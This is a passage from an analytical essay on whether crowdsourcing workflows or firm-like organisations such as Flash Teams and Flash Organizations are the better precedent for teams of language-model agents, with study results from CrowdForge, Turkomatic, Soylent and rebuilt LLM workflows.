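The line that calls `complete` on each subtask makes the loop recursive. Every subtask goes back to the start, where workers can decide it is still too big and split it again.

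Suppose a requester asks for a one-page guide to three museums. One worker decides that this is too much work for the pay, so another splits it into one description per museum. Workers judge that the first two descriptions are each small enough for one person to write, and workers write them. The third museum is much larger, so a worker splits its description into visiting information and highlights. Others write these two parts, and someone combines them into one description. A worker then combines the three descriptions into a guide.

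Even this short guide takes 14 steps: six price checks, two divisions, four pieces of writing and two merges. Only the four pieces of writing produce new text. The count assumes that one worker does each step, with no second attempts or votes. For larger requests, the number of steps depends on how often workers decide that a task is too big.

### What can go wrong without supervision

Kulkarni and colleagues reported only partial success when the crowd planned without supervision. Some requests suit the loop better than others, and a short essay should suit it well because most people know its parts and can write one of them in a few minutes.

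A day-by-day road trip plan, which Smus had suggested as a future use for CrowdForge, could be harder to divide, though it looks easy. A worker asked to split the task might write a subtask that amounts to the same task, which the loop would send back to be split again. This is called cycling, and it can make a plan long and repetitive.

Suppose workers split any task they find too big for one person into three subtasks. If they find one in three tasks too big, each task leads to one new task on average. If the share is higher, the plan can keep growing without limit. With six subtasks per split, the threshold falls to one in six. The loop relies on subtasks being smaller than the tasks they came from, so that fewer and fewer need splitting. A subtask that restates its parent is just as big, so the next worker has as much reason to split it.

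A worker can also misread a subtask. If a request concerns department chairs, the people who run academic departments, a worker who sees the word "chairs" without the rest of the request could return a list of furniture. The mistake could remain even if that worker and everyone who later merges or formats the list work carefully.

Kulkarni and colleagues called this sort of failure derailment, in which a worker misunderstands a task or divides it badly and the later work goes toward the wrong goal. The bad outline in CrowdForge was a smaller example, and Yan's imagined agent that builds a Super Mario background for a Flappy Bird clone is another. Workers could derail a request in more places in Turkomatic because they decided how to divide the work at every level.

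They used the term "starvation" for tasks that nobody takes. A subtask that one worker wrote for another might have looked vague or badly paid to someone who did not know the project. In the loop above, a merge needs the results of all the subtasks, so one unclaimed task can delay everything that depends on it. CrowdForge's software moved on when tasks expired, which kept the work going but risked leaving gaps in the result.

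### Why voting on plans may not help

An obvious defense is redundancy, which had worked well for Crowdproof. Several workers could divide the same task in different ways, and others could vote for the best plan. The vote would help only if voters could tell which plan would work. They might instead prefer the most detailed one, which has more points where something can go wrong.

A voter comparing two plans for a road trip can see how many things each one covers, but not how well strangers will carry it out. A long list looks thorough, but its subtasks may overlap, nobody may want one of them, or someone may misread one. These problems appear after the vote, so the voters don't have to deal with them.

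A longer plan can be much more likely to fail. Suppose workers complete each subtask correctly 95 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the result is good only if every subtask is correct. A plan with five subtasks then succeeds about 77 percent of the time, and a plan with 50 succeeds about 8 percent of the time. These figures overstate the danger because real projects can survive some mistakes, especially if someone catches them during a merge. But each added subtask is another chance to fail, even if the subtask itself is sensible.

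Voting corrects random mistakes because careless answers usually differ from one another, so good answers get more support. But if workers shared a bias toward long plans, adding more voters would only make those plans more likely to win.

The same preference may have affected CrowdForge's test of merged outlines. Raters had to predict which outline would lead to the better article, and nobody wrote the articles. An outline that combines ideas from three others could easily have more headings than any one of them. If the raters liked longer outlines, some of the 61 percent may reflect how complete the merged outlines looked. Writing and rating an article from each outline would have shown whether the merged outlines led to better articles.

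### A requester who steps in

Turkomatic let requesters follow the work in real time, edit tasks and answers, and ask workers for a new solution to any part.

Kulkarni and colleagues reported that quality improved substantially when the requester intervened. This is plausible because the requester knows whether "chairs" means people or furniture, and can correct the word before anyone searches for the wrong thing. Deleting a repeated subtask near the top of a plan also removes every task that would have come from it. In the museum example, the requester could correct the first division with one edit, when only two of the 14 steps were finished.

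A requester who steps in also gives the workers new information, and some of the improvement could come from that information rather than from better planning. A test could separate the two effects by giving one group of workers a fuller request and another group a supervisor, with the same budget for both.

Supervision also gives requesters back some of the workflow design that Turkomatic was meant to spare them, because they have to watch for repeated subtasks and misread words. Kulkarni and colleagues still thought this was better than designing everything in advance, since the requester could start from a plan that workers had drafted and correct it. Their titles also changed, from "Automatic, Recursive" design of tasks and workflows in a 2011 workshop paper, listed in *Human Computation* by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), to "Collaboratively" in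 the 2012 paper.

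## The case for crowdsourcing as the closer precedent

A requester who corrected a Turkomatic plan remembered what the whole project was for, which the workers did not. People who think crowdsourcing is the better guide to agent teams expect each worker to know only its own task and sometimes to get it wrong, and they put their effort into the procedure around the workers.

The argument rests on a similarity between a crowdsourcing requester and a developer who calls a language model. Both buy cheap answers that may be wrong, and both can get a different answer by rewording the request.

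Crowdsourcing requesters usually could not train workers who did poor work, as an employer can, and correcting one model instance does not by itself improve the next. In both cases, the workflow has to produce reliable results from unreliable workers. On this view, developers should look first to the methods requesters developed, such as small tasks, repeated attempts and separate checks.

### Models as noisy oracles

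Database researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, explicitly compared language models to crowd workers. In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering via Declarative Crowdsourcing*, Parameswaran, Shankar and colleagues (2024) proposed treating the models as "noisy human oracles", meaning sources that a program can ask for answers but that sometimes give wrong ones. The group pointed out that people and models both follow instructions loosely, make things up and sound confident when they don't know the answer.

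Some remedies also help both crowd workers and AI models. Requesters often made workers explain their answers in a text box so that they would spend time on the task instead of answering at random. Developers ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which helps it avoid mistakes.

Some members of the group had worked on crowdsourcing more than ten years earlier, when database researchers built systems for declarative crowdsourcing. In these systems, the user states a goal, such as sorting a list, and the system decides which questions to ask the crowd within a budget. The group wanted the same for language models and ran four small tests of the idea.

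In one test, gpt-3.5-turbo ranked 20 ice cream flavors by how chocolatey they were. When it got the whole list in one request, it put the flavors with "chocolate" in their names first and ordered the rest almost at random. Its ranking scored 0.526 for agreement with one made by people, where 1 means an identical order. Having the model rate each flavor from 1 to 7 barely raised the score, to 0.547. Having it pick the more chocolatey flavor in each of the 190 possible pairs, then ranking the flavors by number of wins, raised the score to 0.737 but used about 85 times as much text as the single request.

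In another test, Anthropic's Claude 2 put 100 random words in alphabetical order. Over three trials it left out four, seven and four words, and in two of them it added a word not on the list. A program found these errors by comparing the model's list with the original. It deleted the added words, had the model compare each missing word with every word already in order, and inserted the word where the fewest comparisons contradicted its position. The corrected lists scored 0.990 on average. Ordinary software could sort the words perfectly, but the test shows how a program can keep most of a flawed answer and repair the rest by asking the model small questions.

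The group also asked gpt-3.5-turbo whether the two citations in each of 5,742 pairs referred to the same publication. When the model answered yes, it was right 95 percent of the time, but it found only half of the duplicates. The program then counted citations A and C as a match whenever the model had matched both to B, even if it had answered no for A and C. With some extra comparisons between similar citations, this rule raised the share of duplicates found from 50 to 59 percent, while the share of matches that were correct fell to 92 percent.

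In these tests, the group turned off the model's random sampling, so it should give the same answer whenever it got the same question. Asking it five times, as Soylent asked five people, would have added nothing. The program instead asked different questions whose answers could be used to correct one another.

The last test was less favorable to the workflow. It involved filling in missing details in restaurant and product records. A simple program looked up the three most similar records, and the system asked Anthropic's Claude only when those records disagreed. This combined method was correct for 85 percent of restaurants and 88 percent of products, compared with 59 and 82 percent when the model did all the work, and it used about half as much text. But when the group added three examples to each request, the model working alone matched the combined method on restaurants, at 90 percent,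 and beat it on products, 92 percent to 88. The combined method still used less text.

All four tasks had checkable answers. Parameswaran and colleagues left open-ended work, such as the requests that Turkomatic handled, for later research. They also noted that crowd workers tend to rush, while models are more likely to invent facts and to build on their own errors as they write. They added that raising the pay attracts different workers, whereas a model's fee has no such effect.

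The advocates disagree about one supposed likeness, sensitivity to small changes. Parameswaran and colleagues wrote that small changes in wording can have an outsized effect on models but not on crowd workers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded from their review that small changes can have dramatic effects on both. If Parameswaran and colleagues are right, a task page that worked well for a crowd could still be a poor prompt.

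### A program that remembers for the workers

A workflow also needs somewhere to keep its results while workers come and go. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) described a toolkit for writing programs that hired Mechanical Turk workers for some of their steps. Bernstein and colleagues used the toolkit for Soylent. A program that hires workers this way might wait several days for answers from hundreds of people. If the computer restarted or the program hit an error, it would lose everything in its working memory, including answers the requester had paid for.

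Little and colleagues solved this with a method they called crash-and-rerun. The program stores the result of each expensive step in a database. Whenever it stops, it later restarts from the first line and reads the stored results from the database instead of buying them again.

One sample TurKit program asks five workers, one after another, for something fun to see in New York City. It shows each worker the ideas so far, then has workers vote on pairs of ideas to sort the list. On its first run, the program posts the first question, finds no answer yet and deliberately crashes. TurKit runs it again after a set interval. The program finds a record that it has already posted the question, so it only looks for the answer. Once an answer arrives, it stores the answer, posts the second question and crashes again. By the time it has the fifth idea, it has started from the top at least six times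 and paid for each idea once.

The programmer marks each step that must not be repeated with a command called `once`. These include steps that cost money, steps that would cause trouble if repeated, such as approving a worker's answer, and random choices. For example, a program that sorts a list might begin by choosing a random item and asking workers to compare the others with it. If it chose a different item after a restart, it would have to pay for new comparisons, so it stores the choice.

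Because TurKit stores the answers in a database, a programmer can fix a mistake halfway through a project and continue. However, the stored steps must stay in the same order. If the programmer swaps two similar steps, TurKit can give each one the other's stored result without detecting the error. Little and colleagues reported that 20 TurKit programs had posted almost 30,000 tasks in a year.

A crowdsourcing workflow doesn't need any worker to stay, because a database keeps each worker's contribution. The program chooses which part of it to show the next worker on the task page. The same method suits model instances, whose answers cost money and vary at random. If a program stores every answer, it can start a new instance after a failure and give it the saved text.

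If the orchestrator is itself a language model, it might choose a different next step after a restart, and the stored results would no longer fit. The program around it can avoid this by also storing the orchestrator's decisions and replaying them.

Agents that act outside the program are harder to restart safely. TurKit records a step after it succeeds, so a program that failed after posting a task but before recording it would post the task again. On Mechanical Turk this might waste a few cents, but an agent could repeat a payment or send a customer the same e-mail twice. The database contains only what workers submitted, so a later instance can learn why an earlier one rejected an option only if the earlier one wrote down its reasons.

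### Rebuilding the workflows with models

Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023) argued in *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* that language models fit easily into crowdsourcing workflows. In Find-Fix-Verify, one model could classify errors, another write the corrections and a third check them. They thought other workflows could be adapted similarly, but did not test this.

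Wu and colleagues tested language models as the workers in six crowdsourcing workflows, which students rebuilt for a course assignment. The results varied greatly with the complexity of the task. Three of the students' versions used Find-Fix-Verify to shorten text. Students compared the results with text from a single plain request, and their preferences were mixed.

The three versions were an incomplete test of Soylent's method because, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, they left out the parallel attempts and checks that Soylent relied on to deal with bad rewrites. The students were therefore mostly testing whether it helps to split the job into steps.

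Wu and colleagues also saw a use for such rebuilds beyond the finished text. A rebuilt workflow shows how well a model does each subtask, so a designer can assign some steps to models and others to people.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues drew eight general strategies from their review, such as collecting different answers, checking results and matching tasks to workers' abilities. They separated these strategies from the tactics used to carry them out, such as asking five workers the same question. They then built more complete versions of three crowdsourcing workflows with gpt-3.5-turbo and compared them with single requests to the same model. From these rebuilds, they concluded that the strategies carry over from crowds to models but the tactics often need redesigning.

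#### Cascade: sorting items into categories

Cascade is a crowdsourcing workflow that sorts a list of items into a tree of categories, 32 items at a time. Some workers suggest categories, others choose the best suggestions, and others decide which categories fit each item. The program then deletes categories with few items, merges similar ones, and repeats the process until every item has a place.

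Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their version on three lists of 67 to 100 nouns and compared it with single requests for a finished tree, some of which also gave a target number of categories. About 84 percent of the 129 trees from single requests left out at least one item, and together they contained 51 items that were not on the lists. The workflow did not omit or add any items.

The workflow also made more detailed trees, with 64 categories across the three lists compared with 14 from the plain single request. When the researchers checked the trees without knowing which method had made them, they found 11 misplaced items for each method, though the workflow had many more categories in which to make errors. A user could also change the limits for deleting and merging categories and get almost any number of categories from 2 to 20, or decide whether "stuffed animal" belonged under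 "animal".

This took about 18,900 model calls and 44 minutes, compared with one call and 24 seconds. Most of the calls were short because each compared one item with one category. The original crowd took 43 hours to sort three other sets of items.

The perfect record on missing and invented items came mainly from the program, which kept the list and asked about each item on it. The model never had to copy out the whole list, so it could not lose part of it. A program could also have checked the tree from a single request and asked about any missing items, as Parameswaran and colleagues did with their missing words, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not include such a check in their single-request test. The result shows the value of having a program keep the list, but not that the job needed thousands of calls.

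#### Soylent: shortening text

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the rebuilt version of Shortn on 100 news articles of more than 500 words, asking for lengths between 100 and 500 words. A plain request to shorten an article produced about 126 words on average, whatever length the user wanted. Giving the model a target length helped, especially when the target was short. The workflow was the most accurate at longer lengths but, much like the original crowd version, could not shorten very far. It also let the user choose among lengths without making another request.

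The researchers used a different language model to measure how predictable the texts were, as a rough guide to fluency. They were surprised that the workflow's texts scored better than those from any single request. But when they read shortened versions of the five original Soylent texts, they found abrupt endings and transitions in the workflow's output, because it had edited each part separately. The plain request merged sentences better, while the workflow kept more of the writer's own voice.

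The three stages carried over to the model, but its edits were much coarser than the crowd's. Across the five texts, the crowd made 42 edits to phrases and 12 to whole sentences, while the model made 12 to phrases and 36 to whole sentences.

Another test gave the model a single request to find passages, fix them and verify the results in one reply. Its output was closer to the workflow's than the plain request's was, and it took 44 seconds compared with the workflow's 105, but it was consistently less accurate at reaching a target length. This suggests that part of the benefit came from giving the model a procedure to follow rather than from using separate workers with separate contexts.

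#### Mechanical Novel: writing a story

In Mechanical Novel, crowd workers write a short story in scenes from a prompt. They then revise it in rounds, each time suggesting changes, voting for the best suggestion and rewriting scenes to include it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran five rounds with their model version and let the user tick boxes to see the story with different combinations of the suggested changes.

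The workflow offered about 20 versions of each story on average, compared with about four when the researchers asked the model directly for different combinations. About 98 percent of the changes in the workflow's stories were intended, compared with 77 percent for the direct requests.

The workflow's suggestions were also more varied. Plot events and new characters accounted for 39 of the 50 suggestions made in response to a single request, compared with 48 of the workflow's 100. The workflow's other suggestions included emotional detail, plot twists and changes of perspective.

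The researchers then had 200 Mechanical Turk workers compare the workflow's stories with stories from a single request. More workers preferred the workflow's stories for originality (137 to 63), imagery (124 to 76) and style (118 to 82). The single-request stories did slightly better on coherence and plot. Overall, workers preferred the workflow's stories 112 to 88, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if workers had no real preference.

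Length may have helped the workflow, as it may have helped CrowdForge's articles. In the comparison of how well the two methods controlled the plot, the workflow's stories averaged 643 words and the other method's averaged 276. To produce its longer, more varied stories, the workflow took about 2,400 calls and 24 minutes per run, compared with one call and 22 seconds for the other method.

Some of the workflow's stories had faults that a writer with the full text in view might have avoided. Three repeated information, and another confusingly used "she" for two different characters. The workflow revised one scene at a time and gave the model only a summary of the rest. As in Shortn's sentence about the computer key, edits that were reasonable on their own could produce a faulty text when combined.

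### What had to change

The researchers could not just send the crowd's task pages to a model. The table shows the main changes they made.

| Workflow | With crowd workers | With gpt-3.5-turbo | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Several people got the same instructions | Parallel calls got different prompts | The answers were too alike |
| Cascade | A worker suggested categories for eight items at a time | Each call covered one item | The model lumped items together |
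| Cascade | No matching step | Code deleted categories containing "and", "or", commas or slashes | The categories were too broad |
| Soylent | One Find task and one Fix task covered every kind of cut | Separate calls for editing, merging and deleting | The model did better with one kind of change at a time |
| Soylent | Workers checked grammar and meaning | Code also checked that the passage existed, the rewrite was shorter and quotations were unchanged | The model invented passages, altered quotations and failed to shorten |
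| Mechanical Novel | Workers voted for the best suggestion | Three more checks came before the vote | The suggestions were generic or repeated earlier ones |
| Mechanical Novel | Workers saw the whole story and chose which scenes to revise | The program went through the scenes in order and supplied a summary | The full story used too much of the context |

Most of these changes made the tasks smaller. Soylent's designers had already divided editing into small tasks for people with a minute or two to spare, but the model needed even smaller ones. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that models needed more explicit instructions than crowd workers, although vague wording confused people too.

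Other changes made up for the model's lack of common sense. Nobody had to tell a crowd worker that a shortened sentence should be shorter, or that quotations must stay as they are. The researchers added each of these checks after seeing the model fail, so a designer who copies a crowd workflow can't be sure in advance which unstated instructions the workers had been following.

Where they could, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used ordinary code for checking, which they found more reliable than asking the model. Code can compare the lengths of two passages or search for a comma, but it can't detect whether a cut has changed the meaning. Soylent gave that question to its Verify workers, and the researchers had trouble getting gpt-3.5-turbo to do the same job. They suggested that the user could do it instead.

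Giving the model more information sometimes made its output worse. The researchers tried to prevent repetition by showing the model a list of earlier story suggestions and telling it to avoid them. If anything, the new suggestions seemed more like the old ones. Letting the model make a suggestion without the list, then checking for repeats in a separate call, worked better. Separate, memoryless workers were useful here because the worker making the suggestion had not seen the ideas it was supposed to avoid.

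Several of these changes addressed limits of gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers expected that newer models might cope with larger tasks and that developers would need to reconsider how much context to give as the limits grew. Models can now accept far longer texts, so a developer would no longer need to cut a news article into blocks of ten sentences. A better model might also need fewer checks for simple mistakes. The rebuilds therefore give little idea of how much the same workflow would improve a current model's results.

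### What the tests can support

Newer tests that replace crowd workers with models have also looked at single judgments. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (Ferrazzo, 2025) repeated two language studies with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In one of the original studies, 34 people who had grown up with Spanish and English chose a masculine or feminine Spanish article to go before an English noun. Ferrazzo ran the model separately for each participant, so one simulated participant's answers could not influence another's. A run took about 72 seconds, and Ferrazzo estimated that a person would need 25 minutes.

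The model followed the same broad pattern as the people but was more regular. For English nouns such as "border", whose Spanish equivalent (*frontera*) has a typically feminine ending, people chose the feminine article 55 percent of the time and the model 88 percent. The original study was about how bilingual people choose, so for that purpose the model's regularity is an error, though Ferrazzo described it as the model outperforming people.

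Tests of this kind leave out the workflow, which is the part of crowdsourcing that matters most to the argument. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) reports a similar criticism of studies in which GPT-4 labeled data more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers. Critics said these studies focused on individual workers and neglected the whole process of collecting and combining their labels. If reliability comes from the workflow, a fair test has to compare workflows.

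The rebuilt workflows come closer to this, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared them with single requests, not with a team of agents that had lasting roles, a manager, and the same job and budget. Their results support using a workflow for some jobs, especially when a program can keep track of the parts, but provide little evidence on whether a crowd or a firm is the better model for that workflow.

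A more practical argument for the crowd precedent is that models remove some obstacles that limited crowdsourcing. Workflows in which workers debated an answer needed several people online at once, and requesters sometimes paid workers to stay available. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote that several such systems produced impressive results on paper but were too complex for wide use. A program can call a model at any time, so designs that were impractical with people may now be worth trying.

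Some of the crowdsourcing designs in the review already resembled firms. They gave workers roles taken from newsrooms and product teams, and some arranged the workers in a hierarchy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommended trying more designs like these with models for open-ended creative work, including a hierarchy of roles.

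## The case for the firm as the better model

Some people who built crowdsourcing workflows came to think that crowds should work more like companies. In a set of slides, Michael Bernstein (2017), the first author of the Soylent paper, argued that what gives crowdsourcing its leverage also keeps it from reaching complex, open-ended goals, and proposed crowds "structured not like algorithms, but like organizations".

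Nobody can list every step of a large design or engineering project in advance, because what people learn in the early steps changes what the later ones should be. Kittur and colleagues similarly wrote in 2013 that one person may be unable to specify all the subtasks beforehand and that the subtasks may change along the way. Someone therefore has to keep the goal in mind, change the plan when it no longer fits and answer for the whole result. Firms give these duties to people with defined roles and ranks, and they set shared standards so that the parts fit together.

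Requesters on Mechanical Turk had only weak versions of a firm's controls, because they could not watch the work and workers could leave if they disliked a penalty. Kittur and colleagues thought hierarchy would let crowds take on more complex jobs, though some workers preferred to work without it. One told them that the lack of hierarchy was among the most satisfying things about the site, because anyone could be their own boss.

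### What the early systems borrowed

CrowdForge took its three types of task from computing, but it also drew on organizational research, especially Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's work on how activities depend on one another. In one common case, one person needs what another produces, as when someone has to settle an article's outline before others can write the sections. Offices and computer networks both have to manage such dependencies, so CrowdForge's use of the idea doesn't favor either model.

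Jabberwocky, another system from 2011, kept workers' real identities, profiles and relationships, which Mechanical Turk had removed. In *The Jabberwocky Programming Environment for Structured Social Computing*, Ahmad, Battle and colleagues accepted that interchangeable workers make it easier to find enough people, but argued that a crowd without identities, expertise or social ties can do only a limited range of tasks. A Jabberwocky program could ask a graduate student to review a technical paper and then ask the student's adviser to check the review. It could also ask someone's Facebook friends to find them in a photo, which strangers could not do by voting, however many or careful they were.

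Copies of one model have no such differences to record. A similar profile could still help a team that combines different models or gives each agent access to different files.

### Flash Teams: experts with a plan

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues replaced anonymous workers with designers, programmers and other specialists from oDesk, a freelance marketplace that later became Upwork. Each task, or block, had an input, instructions and an output. In one team, a designer turned a rough sketch of an app into a mock-up, a usability researcher listed its faults, and the designer revised it. A programmer then built a working version, the researcher tested it on at least three people, and the programmer fixed the problems.

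A web program called Foundry stored the plan, notified workers when their tasks could start, and recalculated the schedule when someone finished early or late. For each task, the requester also named a "directly responsible individual", who acted as a manager for that task only, coordinating the others and making sure that the work was good and on time.

Three such teams built app prototypes for about $740 to $1,270 each. The researchers also combined nine teams to prototype an online course platform with three illustrated lessons for $3,801. One lesson, on singing from the diaphragm, featured a professional from the Frankfurt Opera.

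They then ran a controlled experiment in which six teams, with 22 experts in all, each built a simple party-planning app from the same sketch. Three teams followed the workflow. The other three had the same chat and shared folder but made their own plans.

| | Teams with the workflow | Self-managed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, all members combined (average) | 13 h 2 min | 23 h 47 min |
| Range of hours worked | 11 h 2 min to 14 h 13 min | 14 h 30 min to 29 h 20 min |
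| Range of time by the clock | 17 h 16 min to 24 h 10 min | 12 h 24 min to 37 h 3 min |
| Average cost | $264 | $455 |

All six apps met the researchers' standard for quality, so the benefit was fewer hours and lower cost. The self-managed teams combined steps that should have been separate or did them in the wrong order. People waiting for a colleague, especially the designers, invented extra work. When a programmer left one of these teams, the replacement had to start from scratch, while teams with the workflow could replace someone quickly.

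The experiment was very small, with only three teams in each group. All three workflow teams used fewer hours than any self-managed team, which is the most favorable result for workflows among the 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three. That gives the reported p = 0.05, the lowest value this test could produce with so few teams. The fastest team in elapsed time was self-managed, and it was the only team to finish within the experiment's 13-hour target.

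The experiment supports having a plan more than having a firm. The slower teams had no manager, and the faster ones followed steps the researchers had fixed in advance, based on a standard method for designing apps. Retelny and colleagues wrote that later studies should compare flash teams with teams led by project managers. In *Research Statement*, Bernstein claimed that flash teams at the consulting firm Accenture had made high-quality products for a sixth of the usual cost, but he did not describe the products or the comparison.

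### Flash Organizations: changing the plan

The researchers next tried flash teams on more open-ended goals, and the teams kept failing because nobody could divide the goals fully in advance. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues responded by giving the crowd a structure that its members could change as they worked.

"Flash Organizations" starts from a problem that also affects model instances. Employees get better at working together over time, but people who have just met cannot rely on that. Film crews and disaster response teams manage because everyone knows what each role involves, so a boom operator, who holds the microphone, can work with a grip, who handles equipment, even if they have never met. A flash organization therefore consisted of roles arranged in teams, often with a team lead, under one overall leader. Freelancers had to pass a test task of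 one to three hours before joining the pool for on-demand hiring.

Workers could ask for more time or propose new tasks, new roles or a different hierarchy. To do so, a worker copied the organization's current structure in Foundry, edited the copy and sent it to the person one level up, who could accept or reject it. Programmers propose changes to shared code in a similar way. Someone one level up also reviewed finished tasks and could send them back.

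The researchers recruited three leaders from outside their team and gave each a budget and six weeks. One leader, a medical student, wanted an app for ambulance crews to send reports on injured patients ahead to the hospital. Another led the making of a storytelling card game, and the third led the building of a web portal for planning workshops at Accenture. The three organizations used 93 crowd workers in 24 teams. They completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours of work and cost about $89,000. Half of the tasks took more than three hours, so the work was very different from microtasks.

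The plans changed 566 times. When the medical student showed an early version of the app to local users, they pointed out that it did not suit severe injuries, and the team added 15 tasks to redesign it. He also began to worry about federal privacy rules for medical records. No one on Upwork had the right expertise, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt to study the rules and connected the engineer with a compliance officer at the university. With about a week left, the card game's leaders decided they wanted a mobile app too and hired a new team to build it.

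Valentine and colleagues report that leaders made 9.4 percent of the changes, team leads 68.2 percent and other members 22.4 percent. But their figures for each organization add up to 22.4 percent for leaders and 9.4 percent for other members, so one set must have its labels swapped. The figures for the ambulance project show no changes by other members, although the paper describes a marketer there proposing four. Unless he was a team lead, the mistake is probably in the figures for each organization. In both versions, team leads made about two-thirds of the changes. They were close enough to the work to see problems and had the authority to act on them.

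All three leaders were satisfied, and three independent experts rated the products at least average for their kind. The study had no comparison group because the researchers only wanted to show that crowds could do this sort of work. The workshop portal met its deadline partly because its teams cut back what they had planned to deliver. Some workers said they would have preferred more planning at the start and fewer changes later.

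The title of a later paper, *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018), suggests that no workflow could solve this problem. 1cademy's study notes on the paper, *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)*, give the more moderate conclusion that workflows cope badly with unpredictable situations and changing goals, but their structure still matters, so designers need a balance.

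Firms can have the same trouble with their own workflows. *Workflow From Within and Without*, by Bowers, Button and Sharrock, describes a printing business whose contract required it to use a particular workflow system. The system disrupted the ways staff already ordered work on the shop floor, and they had to accommodate both. A company that fixes every step in advance gives up the flexibility that makes it attractive as a model.

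### Agents with job titles

Agent developers began copying companies soon after language models became good enough to write software. In 2023, well before OrgAgent and *From Skills to Talent*, the well-known systems MetaGPT and ChatDev divided software projects among agents with software-company job titles, such as product manager and programmer.

Flash Organizations offers a good reason to give memoryless workers job titles. Strangers on a film crew can work together because they know what to expect from each role, and a model has been trained on a great deal of text about what programmers and testers do. The word "tester" can therefore replace a long set of instructions. Job titles may also make it easier for other agents to decide where to send work.

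A job title can't give a model knowledge it lacks, though. If the "security expert" and the "programmer" are copies of one model with the same documents and tools, they have the same skills, and the title only changes which skills the model is likely to use. One instance could play both parts in turn, as *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proved for agents that share a full history.

### Which parts of a firm an agent team needs

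Many features of firms deal with the limits of human workers, and developers can leave some of these out. Other features deal with the work itself, so they matter whoever does it.

| Feature of a firm | Problem it addresses | With copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist jobs | Skills are scarce and take years to learn | All copies have the same skills, though different tools or documents can help |
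| Vetting and promotion | Managers don't know at first who is good at what | A test of one copy tells developers a lot about the others |
| Stable teams | Colleagues need time to learn how to work together | A program can pass on a record of earlier work if it fits in the context |
| Salaries and careers | People need reasons to stay and do good work | There is no wage or career, so conduct depends on training and context |
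| Layers of management | One person can't follow everything | The problem remains because contexts are limited too |
| A leader who can change the plan | Goals change, and parts conflict | The problem remains |
| Shared standards | Parts by different workers have to fit together | The problem remains |

Learning on the job explains a lot of what happened in the flash organizations. On the Accenture project, the leader disliked one designer's mock-ups but made him a team lead because the designer was good at leading. That made sense because people differ and a manager finds out how over time. Promoting one copy of a model over another would achieve nothing, since the copies are identical.

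Leaders also rehired the same people for new tasks, so they did not have to introduce newcomers to the project. In *Huddler*, Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) called familiarity a fundamental condition for effective teams and built a system to help crowd workers team up with people they knew. An agent developer can provide some of this familiarity by copying one instance's context into another.

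The medical student's privacy problem involved both kinds of limit. People who knew the rules were scarce, whereas a model instance might already know them or could read them in minutes. But the leader first had to realize that the rules might apply, and an instance asked only to build a data-entry screen might never consider that.

The card game's leaders hired 12 poets to write a short poem for each card, then decided that the poems needed a consistent tone and hired another poet to review them all. Better poets could not have solved this problem, because the set could be uneven even if each poem was good. Twelve model instances might write more alike than 12 poets, but they could still make different choices about rhyme or humor unless one of them saw the whole set or all of them followed the same standard. Soylent's mismatched description of a computer key was a small example of the same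 problem.

### Can a program hold the plan?

Supporters of the crowd model can reply that a program can hold the plan, so the team doesn't need a manager. Flash Teams is good evidence for this. Its program, Foundry, assigned the tasks, kept the schedule and passed on the files, and the teams that used it worked about half as many hours as those that organized themselves. Workflows can also allow for change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found earlier systems that supported creative work with adaptable designs and guidance from the user.

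Foundry could also put together some plans itself. Every task had labels for what it needed and what it produced, so the software could search tasks from earlier projects for a chain that led from what a user had to what they wanted. In the researchers' example, a user has a photograph and wants to appear as a character in a video game. The software finds a fashion designer's task from a theater project, then an illustrator's from an e-book and a 3D modeler's from a product design. The user checks that the result makes sense.

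This method can only reuse tasks that someone has already described, and matching labels don't prove that a plan suits the goal. Foundry could calculate the effect of a late task but could not have discovered that ambulance crews needed a different screen for severe injuries. In Flash Organizations, people decided what to change, and the program kept the plan and merged their changes. Turkomatic also did better when the requester stepped in.

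Language models weaken this objection. After every step, a program can now give an instance the original request, the current plan and the latest results, and ask whether the plan still fits the goal. But an instance that can revise the plan is doing a manager's job, even if it starts each decision with no memory beyond what the program provides, so the two sides then disagree mostly about what to call this arrangement.

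A firm also makes someone responsible for the result. Foundry's responsible individuals were freelancers with hourly rates and public ratings to protect. An AI instance has neither, so a person still has to decide whether the finished work is acceptable and deal with the consequences if it isn't. That person can't read everything that hundreds of instances produce, which is a reason to have intermediate reviewers, as the flash organizations did.

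Agent workflows could also adopt the flash organizations' way of proposing changes. Kittur and colleagues thought that crowds managed by software would need to be able to raise exceptions and stop and restart a process. CrowdForge's workers could not do this when they got a bad outline. An agent workflow could let any instance tell whoever holds the plan, a person or another instance, that its task doesn't fit the goal. The agents would not need job titles for this, but someone would need the authority to change the plan.

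## How finely work can be split, and how much each worker must see

Workers can report that a task doesn't fit the goal only if they know the goal. Crowdsourcing designers mostly avoided explaining the goal by cutting jobs into pieces that made sense on their own, such as a paragraph to shorten or a fact to find. A team of memoryless agents can copy the crowd's methods if most jobs split this way. Otherwise, each agent needs to know much more about the project, and it may be better to use only one.

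### Too little context and too much

*Crowdsourcing General Computation* (Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues, 2011) described the problem in the same year as CrowdForge. Someone who adds a few lines to an article or a program has to know what needs doing and how it fits the overall aim. If learning this takes longer than the worker is willing to spend, the collaboration becomes expensive or impossible.

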